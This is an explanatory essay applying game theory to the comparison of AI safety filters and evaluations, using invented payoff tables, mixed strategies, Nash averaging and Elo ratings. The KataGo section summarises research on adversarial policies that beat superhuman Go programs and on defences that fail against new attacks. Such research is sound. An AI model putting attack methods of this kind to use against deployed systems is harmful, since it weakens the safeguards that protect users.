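# Comparing AI deployment and safety policies with game theory when no option is best against every adversary

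## Policies, adversaries and what it means that no option dominates

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. A company that releases an AI system faces such a decision, because some people will try to misuse the system and will choose their methods with the company's safeguards in mind. Each option the company considers, such as a particular filter, model size or access rule, is a policy. The adversary is whoever or whatever acts against the policy. A list of the attacks it can choose is enough to describe it in the theory.

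A policy rarely does equally well against every attack. A filter trained on one class of attack may stop nearly all of it but miss most of another class, while a rival filter does the reverse. Anyone who ranks the two has to decide, even if only implicitly, how much each attack counts. Game theory makes that decision explicit, and in some cases it also offers an option that wasn't on the original list.

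### A payoff table

Suppose that a company must choose one of three filters, A, B and C, to screen inputs to a chat assistant. Its testers collect a large number of inputs from two classes of attack, X and Y, and run all of them through each filter. In the payoff table, each filter is a policy with its own row, and each class of attack has its own column. Each entry is the percentage of distinct inputs from that class that the policy blocks, so repeated inputs count once. The figures are invented.

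| Policy | Attack X | Attack Y | Average | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 65 | 40 |
| B | 30 | 80 | 55 | 30 |
| C | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well against every attack and better against at least one. We can then choose between the two without deciding which attacks matter. For instance, a fourth filter that blocked 85 of X and 35 of Y could be rejected because A does better against both. But none of A, B and C dominates another. A blocks the most of X, followed by C and then B, and the order is reversed for Y.

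The last two columns of the table give two ways to rank the policies even though none dominates. A has the highest average, 65, while B and C tie at 55. A policy's guarantee is its lowest payoff against any attack in the table. C has the highest guarantee, 55, followed by A at 40 and B at 30.

The average assumes that half of all attack inputs belong to class X, so it is less neutral about the adversary than it looks. If the test set had held one X input for every four Y inputs, the averages would have been 50 for A, 70 for B and 55 for C, and the company would have bought B. If a share q of the inputs belongs to X, A blocks 40 + 50q per cent of them and B blocks 80 − 50q per cent. These are equal at q = 0.4, with A better above that share and B better below it. C is never the best of the three, since it beats A only when q is under 0.3 and beats B only when q is over 0.5. A company with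 a firm forecast of its attackers would therefore never pick C, even though C has the best guarantee.

### Mixing two policies

So far the company has had to choose one filter and keep it. Game theorists call such a choice a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a random choice with stated probabilities. For example, the company could send each request to A with probability p and to B with probability 1 − p.

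Against attack X this mixture blocks, on average, 90p + 30(1 − p) = 30 + 60p per cent of inputs. Against attack Y it blocks 40p + 80(1 − p) = 80 − 40p. As p grows, the first figure rises and the second falls. An attacker who knows p will use whichever attack has the lower figure, so the guarantee of the mixture is the smaller of the two, and it is highest where they meet:

30 + 60p = 80 − 40p, which gives p = 1/2.

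At that point the mixture blocks 60 per cent of X and 60 per cent of Y. It beats C in both columns, which neither A nor B does alone, so C is dominated by a mixed strategy but not by a pure one. Textbooks distinguish the two cases for this reason, and *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) treats them under separate headings. Any p between about 0.42 and 0.62 also beats C, giving more than 55 in both columns.

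The attacker can also randomise, using X with probability q and Y with probability 1 − q. The expected block rates are the same as for a test set with a share q of X inputs: A blocks 40 + 50q per cent, B blocks 80 − 50q and C blocks 55. The attacker wants to minimise the block rate of the company's best reply, which is lowest when A and B are equal, at q = 0.4. A and B then each block 60 per cent, and C blocks 55. The company can secure at least 60 per cent by its own choice of probabilities, and the attacker can hold it to at most 60 per cent by setting q = 0.4, so the value of the game is 60 per cent.

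In such a solution, improving a policy can, surprisingly, lead the company to use it less often. Suppose that engineers improve A until it blocks all of X, with everything else unchanged. The value rises to about 61.8, but p falls slightly, to 5/11, or about 0.45. The company needs the stronger A less often to keep X unattractive, so it can use B more often to cover A's weakness on Y.

### The minimax theorem and Nash equilibrium

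If both sides had to use pure strategies, the company could guarantee 55, with C. The attacker could guarantee only that the company would get no more than 80, by using Y. Between 55 and 80 everything would depend on who guessed the other's choice correctly. Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the theory of parlour games"), proved that mixing closes this gap, and that it does so in every finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. This is the minimax theorem. In symbols, if M is the payoff table, y the row player's probabilities and x the column player's, then

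max over y of (min over x of yᵀMx) = min over x of (max over y of yᵀMx) = v,

where yᵀMx is the average payoff and v is the value. The left side is the best guarantee that the company can give itself. The right side is the lowest ceiling that the attacker can impose.

The theorem assumes that the attacker may know the probabilities but does not know which option the draw has produced. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) describes this standard set-up. The company could therefore announce that it sends half of its requests to each filter and lose nothing. An attacker who can see the outcome of each draw before choosing an attack is in a much stronger position, and a later section examines that case.

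The minimax theorem covers two players with opposed interests. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) introduced the general notion of a stable outcome. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one, possibly in mixed strategies. *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004) describes a convenient check called the announcement test. A set of strategies passes if no player would want to reconsider after all players announced their strategies at the same moment.

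No pair of pure strategies in the filter example passes this test. If the company declares A and the attacker declares X, the attacker would rather have declared Y. Against Y the company would prefer B, against B the attacker would prefer X, and against X the company would prefer A again. (This is a cycle in the two sides' replies. The next section covers cycles among the policies themselves, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.) Pairs that include C also fail, because against each attack either A or B does better than C. The pair that passes is the one derived above, in which the company plays A and B with probability 0.5 each and the attacker plays X with probability 0.4 and Y with probability 0.6.

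Nash noted that in the two-person zero-sum case, the existence of an equilibrium is equivalent to von Neumann's result, and all equilibria give the players the same expected payoffs. He added that the payoffs need not be the same across equilibria in general. The zero-sum model is appealing for comparing safeguards in large part because a table may have several equilibria but has only one value, so the company need not worry about which equilibrium the attacker has in mind.

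Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 14* of a course at Princeton, prove that a set of mixed strategies is an equilibrium exactly when every option that a player uses with positive probability is a best response to the others' strategies. A and B must therefore do equally well against the attacker's mixture of 0.4 and 0.6, and each blocks 60 per cent. The company would lose nothing against this mixture by running A all the time, but the attacker would then switch to Y, reducing the blocked share to 40 per cent. Mixing gains the company nothing against the equilibrium attack, but it protects the company against every other attack.

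### Larger tables

With two attacks a pencil is enough. A real comparison might have a dozen safeguards and fifty classes of attack, and then a computer finds the mixture by linear programming, the standard method for maximising or minimising a linear expression under linear constraints. Write aᵢⱼ for the entry in row i and column j, and yᵢ for the probability of policy i out of m. The company's problem is to

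maximise u

subject to y₁a₁ⱼ + y₂a₂ⱼ + … + yₘaₘⱼ ≥ u for every attack j,

with y₁ + y₂ + … + yₘ = 1 and no yᵢ below zero.

The variable u is the guarantee, since the constraints keep it at or below the mixture's average result against each attack. For the three filters, the constraints are 90y₁ + 30y₂ + 55y₃ ≥ u and 40y₁ + 80y₂ + 55y₃ ≥ u, and the solution is y = (1/2, 1/2, 0) with u = 60. The attacker solves a matching program, choosing a probability xⱼ for each attack to minimise v, subject to the condition that no policy blocks more than v on average against the mixture of attacks.

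These two programs are duals of each other, and von Stengel derives the minimax theorem from the fact that dual programs have equal optimal values. The connection goes back to October 1947, when George Dantzig explained his first ideas on linear programming to von Neumann, who responded with an impromptu lecture on duality. Any mixture of policies gives a lower bound on the value and any mixture of attacks gives an upper bound, so when the two bounds are equal, both mixtures are optimal. Someone who has to sign off a release can therefore check a solution by multiplying out the table, without trusting the software that found it.

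There is always an optimal mixture that uses no more policies than there are attacks, so a company with twenty filters and three classes of attack never needs to use more than three filters.

An equilibrium's guarantee covers only the attacks in the table, so it depends on how thoroughly the company searched for attacks beforehand. Suppose that testers later discover a class Z, of which A blocks 20 per cent, B 25 and C 50. The half-and-half mixture's guarantee then drops from 60 per cent to 22.5. If the company solves the program again with the third column, the answer is to use only C, the filter that had looked redundant, with a value of 50 per cent.

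### What "zero-sum" and "symmetric" assume

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. The blocked and unblocked shares in the filter example add up to 100 instead of zero. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Examples of Games*, call such games constant-sum and treat zero-sum as the special case where the constant is zero. Von Stengel shows that adding the same number to every entry shifts the value of the game by that number but doesn't change the optimal strategies.

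The model assumes that the attacker cares only about increasing the unblocked share and the company only about reducing it. It leaves out the innocent users whom a filter turns away and the attacker's effort. Even if the two sides rank the outcomes in opposite order, the game may not be zero-sum. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that once chance is involved, players who rank three outcomes in opposite order may still both prefer the middle one to a coin toss between the extremes, which gives them a common interest. Using average percentages as payoffs rules this out by treating a guaranteed 60 as worth the same as an even chance of 30 or 90. This is often reasonable for a company that handles millions of requests, but much less so where a single successful attack could be a catastrophe.

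The columns also have to be comparable. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) raises this objection to a method that treats a table of AI agents and tasks as a zero-sum game, because the method requires directly comparable scores and the scores of different tasks often are not. Even two columns of percentages may not be comparable, since a missed Y input may do more damage than a missed X input. Suppose it does twice as much, and the attacker also cares about damage. The company should then enter damage in the table, counting each missed Y input double, and minimise the worst column. The best mixture now uses A with probability 3/14, or about 0.21, instead of 0.5, even though the filters are the same.

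A symmetric game is one in which both players have the same options and the same payoffs from them. Chess comes close if each player takes White half the time. So does a contest in which two developers each enter one of the same set of models in a head-to-head trial. If a symmetric game is also zero-sum, its payoff matrix is skew-symmetric, a property that Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) use in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*. This means that if option 1 gains 20 points against option 2, option 2 loses 20 against option 1, and that every option scores zero against itself. The value of the game must also be zero, because any guarantee above zero for one player would be available to the other, and both players cannot gain in a zero-sum game.

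The filter example is zero-sum in the broad sense but not symmetric, because the company chooses among filters while the attacker chooses among attacks. The table has three rows and two columns, and its value need not be a break-even point. Whether 60 per cent is good enough for a release depends on the harm involved, which can't be judged from the equilibrium alone.

### Three readings of a mixed strategy

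"A and B with probability one half each" can describe different arrangements, and the number 60 may not hold for all of them.

On the most literal reading, a device picks a filter at random for each request, much as a tax authority picks returns to audit. Osborne and Rubinstein doubt that the equilibrium concept captures why people randomise. They observe that tax authorities want taxpayers to know the audit strategy and care a great deal which probabilities they use, whereas a player in a mixed equilibrium is indifferent between the options it mixes. The objection has some force as psychology, but it matters less for the company's calculation, which rests on the guarantee that the mixture blocks 60 per cent on average whichever attack arrives, provided each distinct input gets a fresh and hidden draw. That guarantee does not extend to sending the same input again after a failure, since each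 attempt brings a new draw.

In the second reading, the company replaces the draw with a split, permanently giving filter A to half of the user accounts and B to the other half. Holt and Roth describe a population version like this, in which the probabilities are the proportions of individuals who make each choice. If attackers do not know which half an account belongs to, the split works as well as a draw and again blocks 60 per cent. But a fixed assignment gives them time to find out. An attacker who learns that an account sits behind A will use Y, of which A blocks 40 per cent, and one who learns that it sits behind B will use X, of which B blocks 30 per cent. If all attackers learn this, the company blocks 35 per cent on average. Filter C, which looked pointless next to the mixture, would have blocked 55 per cent. Staged rollouts and A/B tests are splits of this sort, so before quoting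 the equilibrium value for one, a company should check how easily users can tell which version is running.

On the third reading, nobody randomises, and the probabilities express what one side believes about the other. The company has settled on a single filter, and "one half each" describes the uncertainty of an attacker who cannot tell which. Osborne and Rubinstein note that the equilibrium then predicts only that each player will use some best response to the equilibrium beliefs, and any option in the mixture is a best response. The protection lasts only while the attacker does not know which filter is in use. If the filter is A and the attacker learns this, the figure is 40.

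The 0.4 and 0.6 in the attacker's equilibrium strategy can also be read as proportions of attacks, since few attackers choose between X and Y at random. They are the proportions that would hurt the company most if it responded as well as it could. Actual traffic may look nothing like them, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to treat them as a forecast. If the company had sound evidence that 80 per cent of attack inputs would belong to class X, running A alone would block 80 per cent of all attacks, while the mixture would still block only 60 per cent. The difference of 20 percentage points is the mixture's regret in that case. Regret becomes important when the company does not know which kind of adversary it faces.

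## Non-transitive matchups

The company in the previous section compares its three filters only by which attack inputs each one blocks. Chess or Go programs, unlike the filters, can play each other. The results usually, but not always, look like a ranking. A comparison is transitive if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. A non-transitive matchup is a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors.

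Researchers use "transitive" and "cyclic" in a looser and a stricter sense. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) considers only who wins more than half the time. It defines a game as fully transitive if it contains no cycle, and fully cyclic if a single loop runs through all the players. *A-PSRO* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) also considers the size of each win. It defines a game as transitive if each strategy has a strength score and the payoff between any two strategies is the difference between their scores, and as purely cyclic if every strategy breaks even on average against all the others. Most real games are partly transitive and partly cyclic.

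### Policies tested against attacks

Against a single attack, each filter has one block rate, and numbers always fall into an order. The same is true for any fixed mixture of attacks, since each filter then has one average. Policies therefore cannot form a cycle as long as the attacks stay the same. The analogue of a cycle is a ranking reversal, in which two policies change order when the attack changes. Filter A is 60 points ahead of filter B against attack X and 40 points behind it against attack Y. (A later section reports reversals of this kind that researchers have measured among language models.)

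A company can still create a cycle by the way it counts. Suppose that it calls one filter better than another if it blocks more inputs on most of the attacks, and that three new filters, P, Q and R, have these invented results:

| Policy | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Q | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| R | 30 | 60 | 90 |

P does better than Q on attacks 1 and 3, Q does better than R on attacks 1 and 2, and R does better than P on attacks 2 and 3. This is Condorcet's voting paradox with attacks as the voters. All three filters average 60, and their ranking against any particular mixture of the attacks has no cycle. The cycle appears only because the rule counts the attacks on which one filter does better than another and treats that count as the result of a match between them.

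### Separating ratings from cycles

For players that do meet, there is an exact way to measure how much of the results a ranking can explain. Take three game-playing programs, again labelled A, B and C, where A beats B by 3 points, B beats C by 1 and C beats A by 1.

| | against A | against B | against C | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | −1 | 2/3 |
| B | −3 | 0 | 1 | −2/3 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

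The matrix of margins is skew-symmetric, or antisymmetric. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, split such matrices with a result called the combinatorial Hodge decomposition. They treat each margin as a flow along a line between two players. Any set of flows is the sum of a part that runs downhill from higher-rated players to lower-rated ones and a part that only circulates. Write mᵢⱼ for the margin by which player i beats player j. Then

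mᵢⱼ = (rᵢ − rⱼ) + cᵢⱼ,

where rᵢ is the average of row i, counting the zero that the player scores against itself, and cᵢⱼ is whatever remains.

In the example, the ratings are 2/3 for A, −2/3 for B and 0 for C. They predict that A beats B by 4/3, but A wins by 3, which leaves a remainder of 5/3. They predict that B loses to C by 2/3, but B wins by 1, which also leaves 5/3, as does the match between C and A. Around the loop from A to B to C and back to A, the rating differences cancel and the actual margins add up to 5. The cyclic part must therefore account for all 5, and the remainders are equal because the decomposition spreads it evenly over the three matches.

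The ratings order the programs A, C, B, but C beats A and B beats C, so only the order of A and B agrees with the match between them. No other ratings give a smaller sum of squared errors against the margins. The two parts of the decomposition are orthogonal, so their squares add up to the total of the squared margins, which is 11. The ratings account for 8/3 of this and the cycle for 25/3, or about 76 per cent of the total.

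A comes first because of its one large win, so it is a sensible choice against an opponent drawn at random from the three, but a poor one against an opponent who can choose C, which beats it. Scoring against an equilibrium mixture of opponents, the subject of the next section, is a way to account for that choice. The example also shows how the two definitions of a cyclic game differ. The game is fully cyclic under Bertrand and colleagues' definition because one loop runs through all the players, but it is not purely cyclic under Hu and colleagues' definition because A does better than break even.

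Balduzzi and colleagues apply the same idea to tables of agents against tasks, which have the form of a table of policies against attacks. They give each agent an average skill and each task an average difficulty. If every score, measured from the overall mean, equals skill minus difficulty, the averages explain the whole table. For the three filters they do not. X and Y are equally difficult, with an average block rate of 58.3 per cent each, so the averages predict that filter A blocks 65 per cent of both, and B and C 55 per cent of both. The remainders are:

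| Policy | Attack X | Attack Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | +25 | −25 |
| B | −25 | +25 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Without remainders, the gap between two policies would be the same against every attack, so the policy with the better average would dominate the other. Remainders don't always reverse a ranking, because they may change the size of the gap without changing its sign. For example, a filter that blocks 95 per cent of X and 60 per cent of Y beats one that blocks 50 per cent of X and 55 per cent of Y on both, even though its lead shrinks from 45 points to 5.

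### What Elo ratings cannot express

The best-known rating system is the one that Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player has a single number, and the predicted probability that player i beats player j depends only on the difference:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)).

A lead of 400 points thus means odds of ten to one. After each match the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was unlikely. Balduzzi and colleagues show that the ratings settle when each player's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. This can happen even when the predictions for individual opponents are badly wrong. For example, rock, paper and scissors all receive the same rating, so Elo predicts even odds for any match between two of them, although the result is certain.

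No choice of Elo ratings can reproduce a cycle of three players in which each is the favourite against the next. Under Elo, the log-odds between two players are proportional to the difference in their ratings, so the log-odds around any loop of three players must add up to zero. In a cycle, all three log-odds are positive, so their sum cannot be zero. Rating each player on several skills and taking a weighted sum doesn't help, because the result is still a single number.

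The published results of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contain a real case of non-transitive matchups among three players. One was a version of AlphaGo that relied on its value network, which judges positions. Another was a version that relied on its policy network, which proposes moves. The third was Zen, a rival program. Earlier researchers had noticed the case, and Balduzzi and colleagues used it to test Elo's predictions.

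| Match | Actual share of wins | Elo's prediction | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. Multidimensional Elo, the extension that Balduzzi and colleagues propose, picks the right one every time. In its simplest form it gives each player a rating r and two further numbers, u and v, and sets the log-odds (with the ratings suitably scaled) to

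rᵢ − rⱼ + uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ.

The added term changes sign when the players swap places, as log-odds must. If each player's u and v are plotted as a point, the term depends on the angle between the two players as seen from the centre. Three players spaced evenly around a circle each have an advantage over the next, as in rock-paper-scissors. Across all eight programs in the data, the extension reduced one measure of the error in predicted win rates from 0.85 to 0.35. Some improvement was to be expected, since the extension fits three numbers per program instead of one. But the three matches in the table show that it improves predictions where Elo's assumption fails.

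A wrong prediction from Elo does not prove that there is a cycle, however, because Bertrand and colleagues show that Elo can misorder players even in a fully transitive game. Suppose that player 1 beats both player 2 and player 3 in 60 per cent of games, while player 2 beats player 3 in 95 per cent. If each pair plays equally often, player 2 collects 1.35 wins per round and player 1 only 1.2, so Elo rates player 2 higher although player 1 beats both of the others. Bertrand and colleagues hold that real games are largely transitive but that their margins don't add up as Elo requires. Anyone who claims that a cycle exists should therefore show the loop itself, as the AlphaGo results do.

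### KataGo and the adversaries that amateurs can beat

The AlphaGo cycle involves ordinary players with different strengths. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) produced a more extreme cycle by training a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. This adversary played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

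Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search, by tricking it into passing too early. After a hard-coded rule was added to prevent this, the adversary lost all 1,000 games. Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the patched program. It exploits large ring-shaped groups of stones that KataGo fails to protect. They call this attack cyclic because of the ring on the board, not because of any cycle between players.

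The second adversary won all 1,048 of its games against the patched KataGo playing without search. It also won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits per move, where visits measure how much KataGo searches. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the unpatched program still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo.

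KataGo beats professionals and therefore amateurs, but amateurs beat the same adversary that beats KataGo. Wang and colleagues treat this loop as the test of whether they had found a weakness, since a program that was simply better at Go than KataGo would beat amateurs too. A Go expert on the team also learned the attack by studying the games, played it by hand and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

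KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions typical of the attack. The original adversary soon won almost no games. After further training against the hardened networks, it used a variant of the same attack to win 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was the developer's own training on selected positions, which had continued into 2024. For the second, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, in case the network type was causing the vulnerability. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program, and the table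 gives the results for some of these adversaries.

| Defended program | Visits per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these adversaries use forms of the ring attack except the one that won 91 per cent, which found an unrelated mistake. The defences did make attacks harder. For example, the adversary that won 81 per cent at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. But that adversary needed less than 5 per cent of the computing power spent on the program it attacked.

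The nine rounds did not cycle back to old attacks. Given a modest amount of search, each hardened version of KataGo typically beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones, but lost to new variants that a human would hardly notice as different. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack was easy, but that none of the defences held against a new one. In the terms of the previous section, each defence repaired a column of the payoff table, and the next search for attacks added another column.

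### The spinning-top hypothesis

If cycles are common among weak players and rare among strong ones, a single ranking becomes safer to use as systems improve. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that the games people enjoy have this structure. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height represents overall strength and width represents the amount of cycling at that strength. The shape is narrow at the upper end because few styles of play survive against the best opposition, and at the lower end because few strategies lose to everything. It is wide in the middle because there are many ways to be moderately good, each with its own strengths and weaknesses.

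Czarnecki and colleagues support the idea of a wide middle with a theorem. If each player can pass n bits of information to the other through its moves while winning and losing are both still possible, the game contains a cycle of at least 2ⁿ strategies (rounded down). In the proof, each strategy has an identity number, which it signals in its opening moves. Both players then consult a fixed list of who should beat whom and play to produce the listed result. The list can follow any pattern, including a single cycle through all the strategies. Noughts and crosses allows 5.58 bits, enough for any pattern among 47 strategies, and Go allows at least 1,000 bits. But nobody plays such strategies, and they accept that the theorem does not establish the shape of the spinning top.

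The experiments used a measure of cycling called Nash clustering. It finds an equilibrium of the whole table of matches, puts all the strategies that this equilibrium uses into the first cluster, removes them and starts again with the rest. In a fully transitive game every cluster contains one strategy, so large clusters indicate cycling. In the example with margins of 3, 1 and 1, all three programs fall into a single cluster. In nine games, including Go on a 3×3 board and StarCraft II, the clusters were largest among strategies of middling strength.

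The sampling is a weak point because noughts and crosses alone has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ distinct strategies, and for most games the researchers used about 1,000 players, which they generated by varying the settings and random seeds of two search methods. Sanjaya and colleagues objected that such artificial players may not resemble human ones, and examined records of human chess instead. Both the cluster sizes and the number of three-player cycles peaked at Elo ratings between 1300 and 1700 in every year they studied. *JiangJun* (2023), which presents a program for Xiangqi (Chinese chess), found the same pattern in over 10,000 human games.

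The chess evidence depends partly on the Elo model. Sanjaya and colleagues compared bands of players with similar ratings rather than individual players, which averages out differences of style within a band. Where two bands had no recorded games, they used the score that Elo predicts, and Elo's predictions contain no cycles. Such gaps are probably more common at extreme ratings, where fewer people play, so the method may itself have narrowed the ends of the spinning top.

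Wang and colleagues present KataGo as evidence against the hypothesis, because the cycle they found includes a player far above human level. A defender of the hypothesis can answer that the upper end of the top belongs to strategies close to an equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit, and that KataGo was never one of them. Czarnecki and colleagues had warned that training can produce very weak strategies that still beat a given opponent. This answer preserves the hypothesis but makes it much less reassuring in practice, since nothing in KataGo's record against ordinary opponents showed that it was lower on the top than it seemed.

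The hypothesis also has a limited scope. In Blotto, where each player divides a fixed force among several battlefields, Czarnecki and colleagues found that the clusters keep growing as play improves, because stronger play requires mixing more strategies. They set Blotto aside as a game made for theorists rather than for enjoyment. But a company that must divide a limited budget among safeguards against many possible attacks faces a problem closer to Blotto than to chess, so it has little reason to expect cycling to fade as both sides become more skilled.

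## Ranking options by equilibrium instead of by average

Two testing teams may record the same class of attack under different names. Suppose this happens to attack Y in the comparison of filters A, B and C, so the payoff table has one column for X and two identical columns for Y. A's average falls from 65 to 56.7 and B's rises from 55 to 63.3, even though the filters and attackers have not changed. A company that buys the filter with the highest average would now buy B instead of A. A vendor of B could deliberately cause the same reversal by contributing extra tests of class Y.

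Balduzzi and colleagues designed Nash averaging to remove this weakness. It scores each option by a weighted average of its results, with weights taken from an equilibrium instead of from the number of tests of each kind.

### Building the game and scoring the options

The method first treats the evaluation data as a game. For data from programs that play each other, two imaginary players each choose a program or a mixture of programs, and the payoff is the margin between their choices, which Balduzzi and colleagues measure in log-odds of winning. For data from filters and attacks, one player chooses a filter, the other chooses an attack, and the payoff is the block rate.

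The next step is to find an equilibrium of this game. A zero-sum game may have several, and Nash averaging uses the one with the highest entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is larger when the probabilities are more evenly spread. Only one equilibrium has the highest entropy, because any average of two equilibrium strategies in a zero-sum game is also an equilibrium strategy, and entropy has a single maximum on a set with that property.

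Each option's score is then its average result against the other side's equilibrium mixture. For the filters, that mixture is 0.4 X and 0.6 Y, as found in the first section, so A and B each score 60 and C scores 55. When Y appears twice, each copy gets 0.3 and the scores stay the same.

| Policy | Average | Average with Y listed twice | Equilibrium score in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 56.7 | 60 |
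| B | 55 | 63.3 | 60 |
| C | 55 | 55 | 55 |

C comes last here, although it has the best guarantee of the three. The equilibrium score shows which filters belong in the best mixture. A company that can install only one filter and expects attackers to find out which one should still compare guarantees and choose C.

In the cycle from the previous section, where A beats B by 3 points, B beats C by 1 and C beats A by 1, the equilibrium weights are 0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.6 for C. Each program's weight is proportional to the margin in the match between the other two. C therefore gets the most weight, even though its rating of 0 puts it between A and B.

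Against this mixture, A gains 3 × 0.2 from B and loses 1 × 0.6 to C, for a total of zero. B and C also score zero, so Nash averaging rates all three as equal. Plain averages put A first, but adding copies of C can change that. With four copies of C in the pool, A's average falls to −1/6 and B's rises to 1/6, while the equilibrium scores stay at zero.

### How far the three properties hold

Balduzzi and colleagues wanted an evaluation method to have three properties. Redundant copies of an option or a test should make no difference (invariance), small changes in the data should have small effects (continuity), and the results should agree with intuition in simple cases (interpretability).

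Invariance to copies follows from the equilibrium condition. A symmetric zero-sum game has value zero, so a mixture is an equilibrium exactly when no program has a positive expected payoff against it. A copy of an existing program adds no new condition. Any equilibrium of the original game therefore remains one when the program and its copies split the program's original weight in any proportion. Conversely, merging the copies in an equilibrium of the enlarged game gives an equilibrium of the original game.

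The proof holds when the equilibrium is unique, as it is for filters A, B and C. It has a gap when there are several equilibria, because the choice among them depends on entropy, which varies with the number of copies. Suppose that one filter blocks 60 per cent of both X and Y, while a weaker one blocks 50 per cent of X and 30 per cent of Y. The company always uses the stronger filter, so the attacker does equally well with either attack, and every mixture of X and Y is an equilibrium strategy. The entropy rule picks half of each, which gives the weaker filter a score of 40. If Y appears twice, the rule gives each of the three columns a third, and the score drops to 36.7. In such cases the best option keeps its score, but the scores of inferior options can change, and two of them may even switch order.

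Balduzzi and colleagues prove that if every measured margin is within ε of its true value, a mixture that is unbeatable according to the measured margins loses by at most ε in the true game. For a table of filters and attacks, the bound is 2ε, so if every block rate is accurate to within 2 percentage points, the computed mixture guarantees a block rate at most 4 percentage points below the best guarantee any mixture can achieve.

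They call this property "quite weak", since it covers the payoff of the mixture but not the weights or the scores. In their example, program 1 beats program 2 by 1 + ε, program 2 beats program 3 by 1 + ε, and program 3 beats program 1 by 1 − 2ε. Up to ε = 1/2, there is a cycle and all three programs score zero. Just above 1/2, program 1 beats both of the others and takes all the weight, and program 2's score drops from 0 to about −1.5. Block rates measured on a few hundred inputs easily contain errors large enough to cause such a jump, so a company should recompute the scores with slightly different block rates before relying on them.

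Interpretability is hard to define, and the proofs cover two extreme cases. The weights are equal exactly when every program breaks even on average against all the others. If the margins are differences between ratings, the top-rated program gets all the weight, or shares it equally with any programs tied with it. Real data usually fall between these extremes, where there is no general formula for the weights.

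### Turning a payoff table into a symmetric game

The theory of Nash averaging is about symmetric games, but a table of filters and attacks has different options on each side. Balduzzi and colleagues make it symmetric by giving both roles to both players. Each player chooses a filter and an attack, and its payoff is the block rate of its own filter against the other player's attack, minus the block rate of the other player's filter against its own attack. If S is the original table, with policies as rows and attacks as columns, the new payoff matrix is

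| | Policies | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Policies** | 0 | S |
| **Attacks** | −Sᵀ | 0 |

where Sᵀ is S with rows and columns exchanged. For example, if one player chooses filter A and attack X while the other chooses B and Y, then A blocks 40 per cent of Y, B blocks 30 per cent of X, and the first player is ahead by 10.

Lanctot and colleagues prove that this double game has the same maximum-entropy solution as the ordinary game between a company and an attacker. The payoff is the difference between two terms, one that depends only on the first player's filter and the second player's attack, and one that depends only on the first player's attack and the second player's filter. Each player can therefore choose its filter and its attack separately, so the double game splits into two copies of the original. In the filter example, both players use A and B with probability 0.5 each, X with probability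 0.4 and Y with probability 0.6.

The construction is a mathematical convenience that adds no information about filters or attackers to the original table. It lets Balduzzi and colleagues apply the same tools to both kinds of data, and Lanctot and colleagues suggest that it also clarifies the link to multidimensional Elo.

The double game can also mislead. Its value is always zero, because each player's expected block rate as a defender, here 60 per cent, cancels the other's. If every block rate in the table were 30 points lower, the value and the mixtures would be the same, but the company would block only 30 per cent of attacks. That difference reappears only when the equilibrium mixtures are put back into the original table. The symmetry also suggests two rivals who attack each other on equal terms, but a company that releases a model cannot make up for a weak filter by breaking someone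 else's.

### Ties, strong attacks and the choice of tests

Nash averaging cannot rank the options that an equilibrium uses, because they must all have the same score. Lanctot and colleagues applied it to eight game-playing agents on 54 Atari video games and got a four-way tie for first place, even though one of the four, Rainbow, did better than each of the other seven agents on most of the games.

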